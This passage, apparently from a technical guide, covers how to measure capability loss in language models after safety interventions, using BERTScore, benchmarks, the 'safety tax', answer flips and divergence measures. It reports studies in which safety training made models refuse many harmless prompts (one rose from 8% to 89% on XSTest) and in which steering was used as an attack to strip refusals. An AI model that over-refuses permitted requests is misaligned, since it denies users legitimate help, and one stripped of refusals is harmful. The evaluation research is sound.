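A single embedding for a whole answer doesn't show which part changed. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced a metric that compares individual tokens. The encoder gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. The program matches every token in the old answer to the most similar token in the new one and averages the cosines, which gives the recall, R. Doing the same from the new answer to the old one gives the precision, P. If the old answer has n tokens x and the new one has m tokens y,

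R = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the new answer leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something. F1 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues designed the metric to compare machine translations with a human translation. A check for capability damage uses the original model's answer in place of the human translation, even if that answer is wrong.

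Raw BERTScores are high even for unrelated texts. Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline, b, by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs, and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). In their results, one German-to-English translation system has a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for the encoder they recommend for English. With that encoder, a raw score of 0.85 is only slightly higher than the average for random pairs.

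### One wrong digit

Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 40 pencils. The original model writes "17 × 6 = 102", subtracts 40 and answers 62. The modified model writes "17 × 6 = 112", subtracts 40 and answers 72. The two solutions are otherwise identical. If each solution has 80 tokens and states both its product and its final answer twice, four of the 80 tokens differ.

If each wrong number has a cosine of 0.9 with the right one and all the other tokens match perfectly, then precision, recall and F1 are all (76 + 4 × 0.9)/80 = 0.995. The 0.9 is an assumption, but even a cosine of zero would only lower the score to 0.95. In practice, the neighbouring tokens would also match slightly less well, because their embeddings depend on context. A correct solution that split the multiplication into 60 + 42 and used different sentences could easily score lower than the wrong one.

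The score also doesn't show which answer is better, because cosine and F1 stay the same when the two texts are swapped. If the original model had written 112 and the modified model 102, the score would still be 0.995, even though the intervention would have corrected a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues published examples of both problems. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to a human translation, once using people's ratings and once using BERTScore. Rank 1 is the most similar.

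| Difference from the human translation | Rank by people | Rank by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| "English" instead of "the German language" | 558 | 131 |
| Tuesday instead of Monday | 413 | 135 |
| 1.80 metres instead of 5 ft 11 in | 124 | 551 |
| "several variables play a role" instead of "multiple variables at play" | 30 | 446 |

BERTScore was still very good at the job it was designed for. When Zhang and colleagues averaged it over all the translations from each of 16 German-to-English systems, the averages correlated at 0.999 with human ratings. An average can rank systems correctly if the worse ones also make more errors of the kind the metric detects. Averaging is therefore little help when a modified model has become worse only at arithmetic.

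An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence. Each token's weight is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it, so a number that appears in 1% of them has a weight of 4.6 and a word that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. In the pencil example, if the four results each had a weight of 4.6 and the other tokens averaged 1, recall would fall from 0.995 to 0.981. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. In their test of BERTScore on sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as the origin and destination of a flight, a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one 68.5% of the time without weighting and 69.3% with it.

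### Planted errors and negated evidence

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested similarity metrics on mathematical reasoning. They took worked solutions to high-school competition problems and damaged half of them, for instance by replacing one number at random. They used Somers' D to measure how well each metric separated damaged from undamaged solutions. Somers' D is the share of all pairs of one damaged and one undamaged solution in which the undamaged one scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

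When each solution was compared with the problem text using BERTScore, D for a single wrong number was 0.029. The undamaged solution therefore scored higher in only about 51.5% of pairs, counting ties as half.

Comparing each solution with the reference solution instead raised D to 1.000, but the undamaged solutions were exact copies of the references, so they got the highest possible score and any change lowered it. Even grammar errors, which leave the mathematics intact, had a D of 0.978. A modified model rarely repeats the old answer word for word, so an evaluator has to distinguish wrong numbers from harmless rewording. This comparison didn't test that because it included no harmlessly reworded solutions.

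A specially trained encoder can do better. When Golovneva and colleagues used a general-purpose encoder to compare whole solutions with their problems, D for a wrong number was 0.078. It rose to 0.698 after they trained the encoder further, with damaged solutions as examples of bad matches. However, the test used the same kinds of errors as the training, so the encoder might do worse on the mistakes a safety intervention causes.

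Similarity can also miss a reversed conclusion. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave seven models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 medical meta-analyses and asked them to write each meta-analysis's conclusion. When the researchers negated the factual claims in the abstracts, the models wrote coherent but false conclusions. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the average BERTScore against the published conclusions was 0.855 with the genuine abstracts and 0.845 with the negated ones, a difference smaller than the standard error of either average. Five of the seven models scored slightly higher with the negated abstracts.

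A panel of three language models used a rubric to score the same conclusions from 0 to 5. Gemini scored 3.16 with genuine evidence and 1.01 with negated evidence, so the conclusions were different enough to tell apart. Rescaling BERTScore wouldn't have helped much. Assuming Ha and colleagues used the encoder that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, rescaling would change Gemini's two BERTScores to about 0.14 and 0.08, both close to the level of random sentences.

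### A test on unlearned models

None of these experiments involved a safety intervention, but Jeung and colleagues compared cosine similarity with other metrics on unlearned models. Most of their experiments used a small Llama 2 model trained on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods and scored the answers using cosine similarity, ROUGE (which measures overlap in wording with the correct answer), and ratings from a language-model judge.

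| Questions | Correlation of cosine with judge | Correlation of ROUGE with judge |
|---|---|---|
| To retain | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| To forget | 0.954 | 0.971 |
| One of each in the same prompt | 0.977 | 0.983 |

Jeung and colleagues present these correlations as evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlations don't show that cosine similarity can replace the judge. Word overlap agreed with the judge about as well, so the embeddings added little here. The methods also produced very different outputs. When asked about one author's parents, a model unlearned by gradient ascent repeated "unique" and fragments of "Kuwaiti", and another model repeated a single character. Other methods produced "I don't know". Almost any metric can distinguish these outputs from a normal answer.

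The metrics' rankings agreed less for methods with similar results. For prompts that combined a question to retain with one to forget, Jeung and colleagues subtracted the forget score from the retain score, so a higher result meant more selective forgetting. When the forget set was 1% of the data, one of their own methods, MP-ME, ranked third of twelve by the judge's scores but seventh by cosine similarity. As with perplexity after model editing, a high correlation across widely varying models doesn't guarantee that the metric ranks similar models correctly.

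Another model's answer about the parents was fluent and correctly described the father as a florist, but it described the mother as a photographer instead of a game developer. This error doesn't count as damage because the question belonged to the forget set. The same kind of error on a retained question would count as damage, but an encoder would probably still score the answer as very similar to the original.

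### Measuring the original model's own variation

Embedding similarity is more useful for finding answers that someone should read. It can flag refusals, gibberish and off-topic answers. When Golovneva and colleagues used another general-purpose encoder to compare solutions with their problems, D was 0.467 for solutions containing a step from an unrelated problem and 0.192 for solutions containing a wrong number.

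No single threshold for a low score works for every dataset, though. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cut-off of about 0.95, which identified repeated steps in one dataset, would have flagged almost every solution in another, including the undamaged ones. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline from the same prompts.

The similarity between old and new answers is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the original model can provide. For each prompt, the evaluator samples two answers from the original model and one from the modified model, with the same settings. The evaluator then compares the similarity between the two original answers with the similarity between an original answer and the modified model's answer. Suppose these similarities average 0.86 and 0.84, respectively, over 400 prompts. If the difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, its standard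 error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005. The drop of 0.02 is four times the standard error, so the intervention has changed the answers, though perhaps only their style.

The sampling temperature has to be above zero because at zero the original model normally gives the same answer twice. The baseline similarity is then 1, and every rewording looks like a change, as in ROSCOE's comparison with reference solutions.

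A modified model that has become repetitive can hide a change. Suppose the original model's answers have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other, while the modified model gives nearly the same stock answer every time, with a similarity of 0.95. The similarity between the two models' answers could then be 0.86, which is above the baseline even though the answers have changed. Sampling the modified model twice as well solves this, because the evaluator can calculate

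D² = S(original, original) + S(modified, modified) − 2 · S(original, modified)

where S is the average cosine similarity between separately sampled answers to the same prompt. If the embeddings are scaled to length one, D² estimates the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings, and its expected value is zero if the intervention changed nothing. In this example it is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1.72 = 0.03.

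The mean can also hide a few severe failures. If 8 of the 400 answers become refusals and their similarity falls from 0.86 to 0.10, the mean falls by only 0.015. The evaluator should therefore sort the answers by similarity, read the lowest-scoring ones, and compare them with the lowest-scoring pairs from the original model. A refusal that repeats much of the question may not be near the bottom, so a separate search for common refusal phrases is also useful.

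Evaluations should report answer length, precision and recall alongside similarity. If a modified model stops halfway through its explanations, precision can stay high while recall falls. Long added warnings can have the opposite effect. F1 can obscure the difference. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' results for twelve image-captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones, while precision had a correlation of −0.11 and F1 had 0.32.

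Encoders also have a maximum input length, which was 512 tokens for the one Golovneva and colleagues trained. Software may drop any text past this limit without warning, so an evaluator should check for this and score long answers in parts. Golovneva and colleagues found that their embedding-based scores varied by about 0.01 unless they fixed the random seed, which is as large as the difference between Gemini's scores with genuine and negated evidence.

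Even with these precautions, the pencil problem would be among the highest-scoring answers, where an evaluator would be unlikely to look. A simple program can search the most similar pairs for differing numbers, names or dates. The evaluator then needs questions with known solutions to decide which answer is right.

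## Choosing benchmarks: which abilities a test covers

A benchmark is a set of questions with known solutions, and its score measures only the abilities those questions require. The score also depends on how much the model has to write and how much of that text the scoring program checks. Four benchmarks often used to test for capability damage differ in both respects.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects from school mathematics to professional law. The scoring program compares a single letter with the answer key, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. GSM8K consists of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The model writes a full solution and the program extracts the final number, so a model that guesses gets almost nothing.

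IFEval contains requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes, for example, an introductory first line. Neither version checks whether the answer is true, so a model could meet every condition with nonsense. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations on writing, mathematics, programming and other subjects, and a language-model judge rates the answers from 1 to 10. The judge can penalise a bad explanation, which the other three scoring programs do not assess. But MT-Bench spreads few questions over many skills, so a loss in one skill barely changes the average.

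### One letter or a whole solution

A drop in accuracy per step lowers scores more on problems with long solutions, which can fail at any step, than on multiple-choice questions that take one decision. For example, a model that gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time solves about 85% of eight-step problems (0.98⁸). If a safety intervention lowers that accuracy to 95%, the score on one-step questions falls by 3 points, but the score on eight-step problems falls by 19, to 66%. This assumes the model never corrects its own mistakes, and a model that checks its work would lose less.

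Guessing also makes a multiple-choice score fall by less than the ability it measures. If a model can answer a share k of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a ten-point drop in k lowers the expected score by only 7.5 points.

Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, ran both kinds of test on steered models, allowing 8 tokens for an MMLU answer and 512 for a GSM8K solution. They score each method both as an attack, in which steering removes refusals, and as a defence, in which it adds them. Only the defence scores concern a safety intervention. The two benchmarks differed most in an attack, where Spherical Steering, which rotates activations with respect to a refusal vector, lowered Falcon3-7B's score from 0.630 to 0.620 on MMLU and from 0.600 to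 0.000 on GSM8K.

The defence scores include similar cases. In the table, RDO is a method that trains its steering vector instead of computing it by averaging activations, ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice school science test, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model and defence | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, unsteered | 0.540 | 0.440 | 0.600 | 26.4 |
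| with RDO | 0.540 | 0.420 | 0.040 | 35.8 |
| with Spherical Steering | 0.520 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 4,603 |
| Falcon3-7B, unsteered | 0.630 | 0.910 | 0.600 | 6.1 |
| with RDO | 0.630 | 0.920 | 0.380 | 6.1 |
| with Spherical Steering | 0.620 | 0.730 | 0.370 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unsteered | 0.557 | 0.500 | 0.640 | 9.5 |
| with RDO | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 9.7 |
| with Spherical Steering | 0.253 | 0.420 | 0.000 | 1,008 |

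Spherical Steering damaged DeepSeek-R1-7B so badly that the researchers described its outputs as "no longer sentences", yet the model still scored 0.520 on MMLU. That collapse shows up in perplexity, but some damage shows up in neither metric. After RDO, Falcon3-7B solved 22 fewer of the 100 GSM8K problems, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while its perplexity and MMLU score stayed the same. The paper's main results include only perplexity and ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy, on which Falcon3-7B also held steady. The GSM8K result is in the appendix, so someone who read only the main results would conclude that RDO did the model no harm.

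It is less clear why the GSM8K scores fell. Bunin and colleagues did not measure whether the defences made the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the failures may be refusals. Others may be unfinished solutions, because 512 tokens is a tight limit for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

Two tests with the same format can also give different results. ARC-Easy and MMLU both use single-letter answers, but Spherical Steering reduced DeepSeek-R1-7B's ARC-Easy score to chance and hardly changed its MMLU score. The unsteered model had already scored lower on ARC-Easy than on MMLU, although ARC-Easy's questions are easier, which suggests that its handling of the answer format affected the scores even before steering.

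### When MMLU is the sensitive test

An older paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), found damage that was easy to detect with MMLU. The researchers steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen here from 24,576. They looked for features active when the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, picked the one that most reliably increased refusals, and held it at a high value for every prompt.

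MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% at the milder of two settings and to 36.0% at the stronger one. GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.5% to 70.0% and 35.6% at the same settings. GSM8K lost more points, but MMLU lost a larger share of its score above chance. At the stronger setting, MMLU's margin over the 25% expected from guessing shrank by three quarters, while the GSM8K score, which guessing barely helps, fell by 57%. Accuracy dropped in every MMLU category, including mathematics. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so excessive caution doesn't explain the drop.

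The steered model picked option C much more often than any other. If it had picked C regardless of the question three quarters of the time and answered the rest as well as the unmodified model, it would have scored 36%, almost exactly the measured result. The drop on GSM8K, which has no answer options, suggests that a preference for one letter was not the only problem. Before concluding that a modified model has lost knowledge across 57 subjects, an evaluator should count how often it picks each letter and repeat the questions with the options in a different order. The damage was also not specific to safety features, since amplifying a feature that made the model talk about philosophy could lower the scores even further.

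Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion. They tested it on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, in which a language-model judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. MMLU was the most sensitive of the three. One of their methods changes a token's activations only when they lie on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest text. Honesty steering with this method lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8%, at a strength chosen to keep judged coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. The researchers explain that ordinary exam questions also fell on the dishonest side, so the method altered text that needed no correction. Compassion steering with the same method lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

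The experiment did not include GSM8K, so it does not show whether performance on long calculations would have fallen more. "Most sensitive" is also a loose description, because a fall of 16 percentage points cannot be converted exactly to a change on a ten-point scale or in a win rate.

A developer who tests only reasoning can miss the largest side effects of steering. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three small models and measured the typical size of the change in behaviours they had not targeted. Reasoning changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, whichever behaviour they steered. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, changed by more than 10 points on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 on the other two models, and the worst single case was a degradation of 76%.

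However, the reasoning result rests on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and the expert-level science questions of GPQA. The researchers also discarded any setting whose average KL divergence from the original model on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Dropping this filter often more than doubled the side effects. Their refusal steering removed refusals, so only their attempts to reduce bias and hallucination count as safety interventions. They found that gentle steering rarely disturbs short answers to reasoning questions, which is compatible with the collapses on GSM8K.

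No single benchmark is the most sensitive in general. Even one method can affect the same benchmark differently from model to model. RDO left MMLU scores unchanged on DeepSeek-R1-7B and Falcon3-7B but lowered the score by 9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Abilities outside the usual tests

GSM8K solutions are longer than a single-letter answer but still shorter than much real work. An agent that repairs a program may read files, run tests and revise its plan over hundreds of steps. If every error is fatal, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes 82% of 200-step tasks, while one that gets 99.5% right completes 37%. The same change would lower the score on eight-step problems only from 99% to 96%. Agents can often recover from mistakes, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a small loss on school arithmetic doesn't guarantee a small loss in agentic work. Testing agentic ability requires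 tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether the repaired software passes its tests.

Long inputs and long conversations also need separate tests. Siu and colleagues ran LongBench v2, which has questions about long documents, and found minimal effects. But when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion by adding the same vector to every token, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18% over a ten-turn conversation, which is much longer than the two turns in MT-Bench.

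Accuracy can also stay constant while calibration gets worse. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose an intervention leaves accuracy at 70% but raises the model's average confidence from 70% to 95%. The benchmark score stays the same, but users can no longer rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. An evaluator who already runs MMLU can measure this with little extra work by recording the probability of each chosen option and comparing it with the share of correct answers.

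An English test can't detect damage to a model's abilities in other languages. The best comparison uses translations of the same questions, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the results. It also needs the original model's scores on the translations, because that model may already have been weaker in those languages before the intervention.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Researchers call the ability a model loses when it is made safer an "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models for this loss and found that it was large.

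They trained three 32-billion-parameter models, built on the same Qwen model, for five passes each over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One dataset, DirectRefusal, had the same short thought before every refusal. The other was a sample of SafeChain, whose answers contain long chains of thought. The results for one model, s1.1-32B, are below, in percent. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics.

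| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason at length. The damage showed up on GPQA even though that test is multiple-choice, probably because a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it picks an option. Whether a test detects damage can depend more on how much the model writes before answering than on the form of the answer.

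One possible explanation is that a thousand copies of the same short thought taught the model to think briefly about everything, in which case much of the ability might be hidden rather than lost. Training a control model on equally short answers to harmless questions would separate the effect of brevity from the effect of refusing. This matters in practice because short examples are cheap to produce, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) give developers a reason to use them. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, they found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did.

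Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the best-documented reply in *RealSafe-R1*, where they claim to improve safety without compromising reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 15,000 reasoned refusals, then used these to train five smaller models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, and the share of safe prompts from XSTest that each model refused outright. These safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, resemble harmful ones. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

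| Parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | TruthfulQA | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +0.1 | −5.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +3.1 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7 billion | +1.2 | −3.1 | +1.4 | −3.6 | +7.3 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −3.0 | +6.4 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | +1.0 | +4.8 | +0.7 | −1.8 | +7.2 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | −0.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +7.6 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

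Mathematics and science scores held up far better than in the experiments with DirectRefusal, but programming scores fell at all five model sizes, by up to 3.6 points. TruthfulQA scores rose at every size, and including them in the average makes the losses on the other tests harder to see. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average of all five tests rose from 55.3 to 56.0, but the average without TruthfulQA fell from 59.5 to 58.5. This four-test average fell at every size except 14 billion.

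The rise in refusals is much larger than any of these changes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe it as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", but the 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 8% of XSTest's safe prompts to refusing 89%. Those prompts are designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer. A developer who tested only competition mathematics would have missed the problem, because those questions give a model no reason to refuse.

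The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both tested DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA, where DirectRefusal lowered the score by 15.2 points, SafeChain lowered it by 1.0, and the RealSafe data did not lower it. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain harmed this model so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attribute their own result to the same principle. The RealSafe training was also gentler, with one pass over the data instead of five and a learning rate ten times lower. Mild training on text that resembles the model's own seems to lower scores on these tests only slightly, but it may also improve safety less. SafeChain reduced this model's share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, another of the three models, it lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points, and harmful answers rose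 slightly.

Later methods build on the same idea or change the training procedure. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model being trained generates its own safety examples, and the paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning, a more modest claim than no loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They define the safety tax as

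T = max(0, J(original) − J(modified))

where J is the average score on a chosen set of harmless reasoning tasks. The result depends on that choice. If the set were the five tests in the RealSafe table, the tax on the 7-billion-parameter model would be zero, because the gain in truthfulness outweighs the loss in programming.

SAVeR² trains a model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step it computes one gradient for each goal, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, following the safety gradient would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

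g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

For instance, if g_s = (1, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (1, 0), which no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it ignores effects that grow with the square of the step size, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

Including reasoning tasks also complicates the test, because extra reasoning practice can mask damage from safety training, as it could with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training. Sun and colleagues use that comparison to derive the correction for a single step, but they define the tax relative to the model before either kind of training.

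### Choosing a small set

A few tests are enough for a first check if they have different weaknesses. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used IFEval, perplexity on Wikipedia text and usually a test from the field in which they had fine-tuned the model, such as GSM8K for mathematics. One method for restoring safety reduced the model's GSM8K score to zero. But the field-specific tests for law and medicine were multiple-choice, so no test in those sets required a long chain of correct steps.

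At least one test should make the model write a multi-step solution that a program can check. GSM8K is adequate for a small model, but it may be so easy for a stronger one that the model can lose ability without its score falling. A stronger model needs harder mathematics, programming or an agentic task. A broad short-answer test such as MMLU covers knowledge that a mathematics test doesn't, and IFEval checks whether the model can follow instructions about the form of its answer. The set also needs harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, as in XSTest. If none of these tests is close to the model's main use, the next test added should be from that field.

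The evaluator should choose the tests before seeing any results and report each score separately, because an average can hide a loss on one test. The output length limit should be long enough for the original model to finish nearly all its solutions. Counting refusals, unfinished solutions and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers shows how much of a drop in score could be due to something other than lost ability.

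## Changed answers and the smallest loss a test can find

Two models can get the same benchmark score while answering many of the questions differently. In one comparison, a compressed model and its original scored the same on 198 questions from an MMLU subject, but each got 34 questions right that the other got wrong. A question that only one of the models gets right is called a flip, so this comparison had 68 flips.

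*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one test. The median flip rate was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy. Flips occurred in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical scores.

Most research on flips concerns models compressed to save memory. Like a safety intervention, compression changes a working model and is supposed to preserve its abilities. Dutta and colleagues proposed flips as a measure of how much a model has changed. They applied six compression schemes to several models and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

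To find out whether flips matter to users, the researchers also ran MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the scheme. They then read the answers and found, for example, that only the original model gave what they considered the correct answer to a question about what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. They picked their ten examples from about 30 questions with similar problems, so the examples don't show how common the mistakes are.

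The scores are suggestive but noisy. All six comparisons for the 70B model use the same score for the original, so one lucky run could make every compressed version look worse. For Llama 2 13B, one 8-bit scheme changed 9% of the right answers on MMLU and 17% of the wrong ones, yet the model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.52 to 6.86. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the judging.

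Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a different reason to look at individual answers. Knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count losses and gains separately. On multiple-choice tests they also subtract the losses that guessing alone would produce. With k options, and accuracies a₀ before training and a₁ after it, that share is

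(1 − a₀)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₁)

For a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, it is 5.6% of all questions. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently, which is reasonable for answers sampled at temperature 0.6, as theirs were. At temperature zero, two nearly identical models mostly make the same guesses, so the formula subtracts too much.

### Why gains nearly match losses

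Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a four-option test any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time.

Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's two most probable options. A small disturbance can swap those options only if the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong. A 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

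Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000 and loses 30 of them. It also changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers, and if a third of those become right, it gains 18. The 48 flips lower accuracy by only 1.2 points. In practice, slightly more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the net loss is smaller.

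This explanation applies to small disturbances with no particular direction. A safety intervention that makes a model refuse some questions turns right answers into wrong ones without correcting any wrong ones, however large the margin was.

### Distance between two models

A flip requires a scored answer. KL divergence and total variation instead compare the two models' probabilities for the next token. If the original model gives token j the probability pⱼ and the modified model gives it qⱼ,

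KL = Σ pⱼ · log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

TV = ½ · Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

An evaluator computes total variation and KL divergence at every position in a text and averages each one. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, so it lies between 0 and 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the original model and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in the modified one, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.022 nats.

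Both quantities correlate with changed answers. In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, the rank correlation between KL divergence and flips on MMLU was 0.981. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined the relationship more closely, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Most of the alterations were forms of compression, and others removed layers or added random noise to the weights. Felicio ran the same text through each copy and its original and counted how often the most probable next token changed. Such a change is not necessarily a flip, since the new token may be just as good.

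The share of changed top tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a range of 0.89 to 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means roughly 4% of the top tokens have changed. KL divergence has no fixed conversion like this, because for small alterations the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of the divergence, multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts.

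The factor varies mainly because KL divergence is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 tokens, and another has 0.25 nats at 4 tokens and none at the other 96. Both average 0.01 nats, but the expected number of changed tokens is proportional to 100 × √0.01 = 10 for the first text and 4 × √0.25 = 2 for the second, a fivefold difference. School mathematics resembles the second text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain.

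Felicio also compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order 11% of the time and total variation 1% of the time. For copies of one model on one text, KL divergence was wrong in only 0.2% of pairs. An evaluator comparing several steering strengths on the same prompts can therefore use either measure, but total variation is safer for comparisons with published figures.

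These results may not apply to safety interventions. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and expects the ratio to hold for alterations that affect the model's predictions roughly as random noise would. A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, so an evaluator should count some changed tokens directly before relying on the ratio.

### Distance and harm

A safety intervention is supposed to change the model, so a large divergence from the original on the forget set or on harmful requests may mean that it worked, whereas any divergence counts against a compressed model because it is supposed to copy the original.

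Even on an ordinary task, the distance between a model's outputs before and after a change doesn't show whether the model got worse. Felicio used two methods to remove some of Gemma 3 4B's weights. Both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Dutta and colleagues themselves call flips "only a warning" that behaviour differs.

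Some evidence suggests that distance can predict harm. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and measured how much its performance fell on six unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in that loss. In a toy experiment with image classifiers, it accounted for 96%.

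*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the same idea on two other datasets. On one, a larger divergence came with more forgetting, but on the other the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was computed from only six trained models, so the negative ones weaken the rule but don't refute it.

If two interventions work equally well, the one with the smaller divergence on ordinary prompts is a reasonable first choice. But even a good correlation across many models doesn't show whether a particular model has lost an ability. To determine that, the evaluator needs a measure that distinguishes improvement from decline, such as accuracy.

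### Flips in an unchanged model

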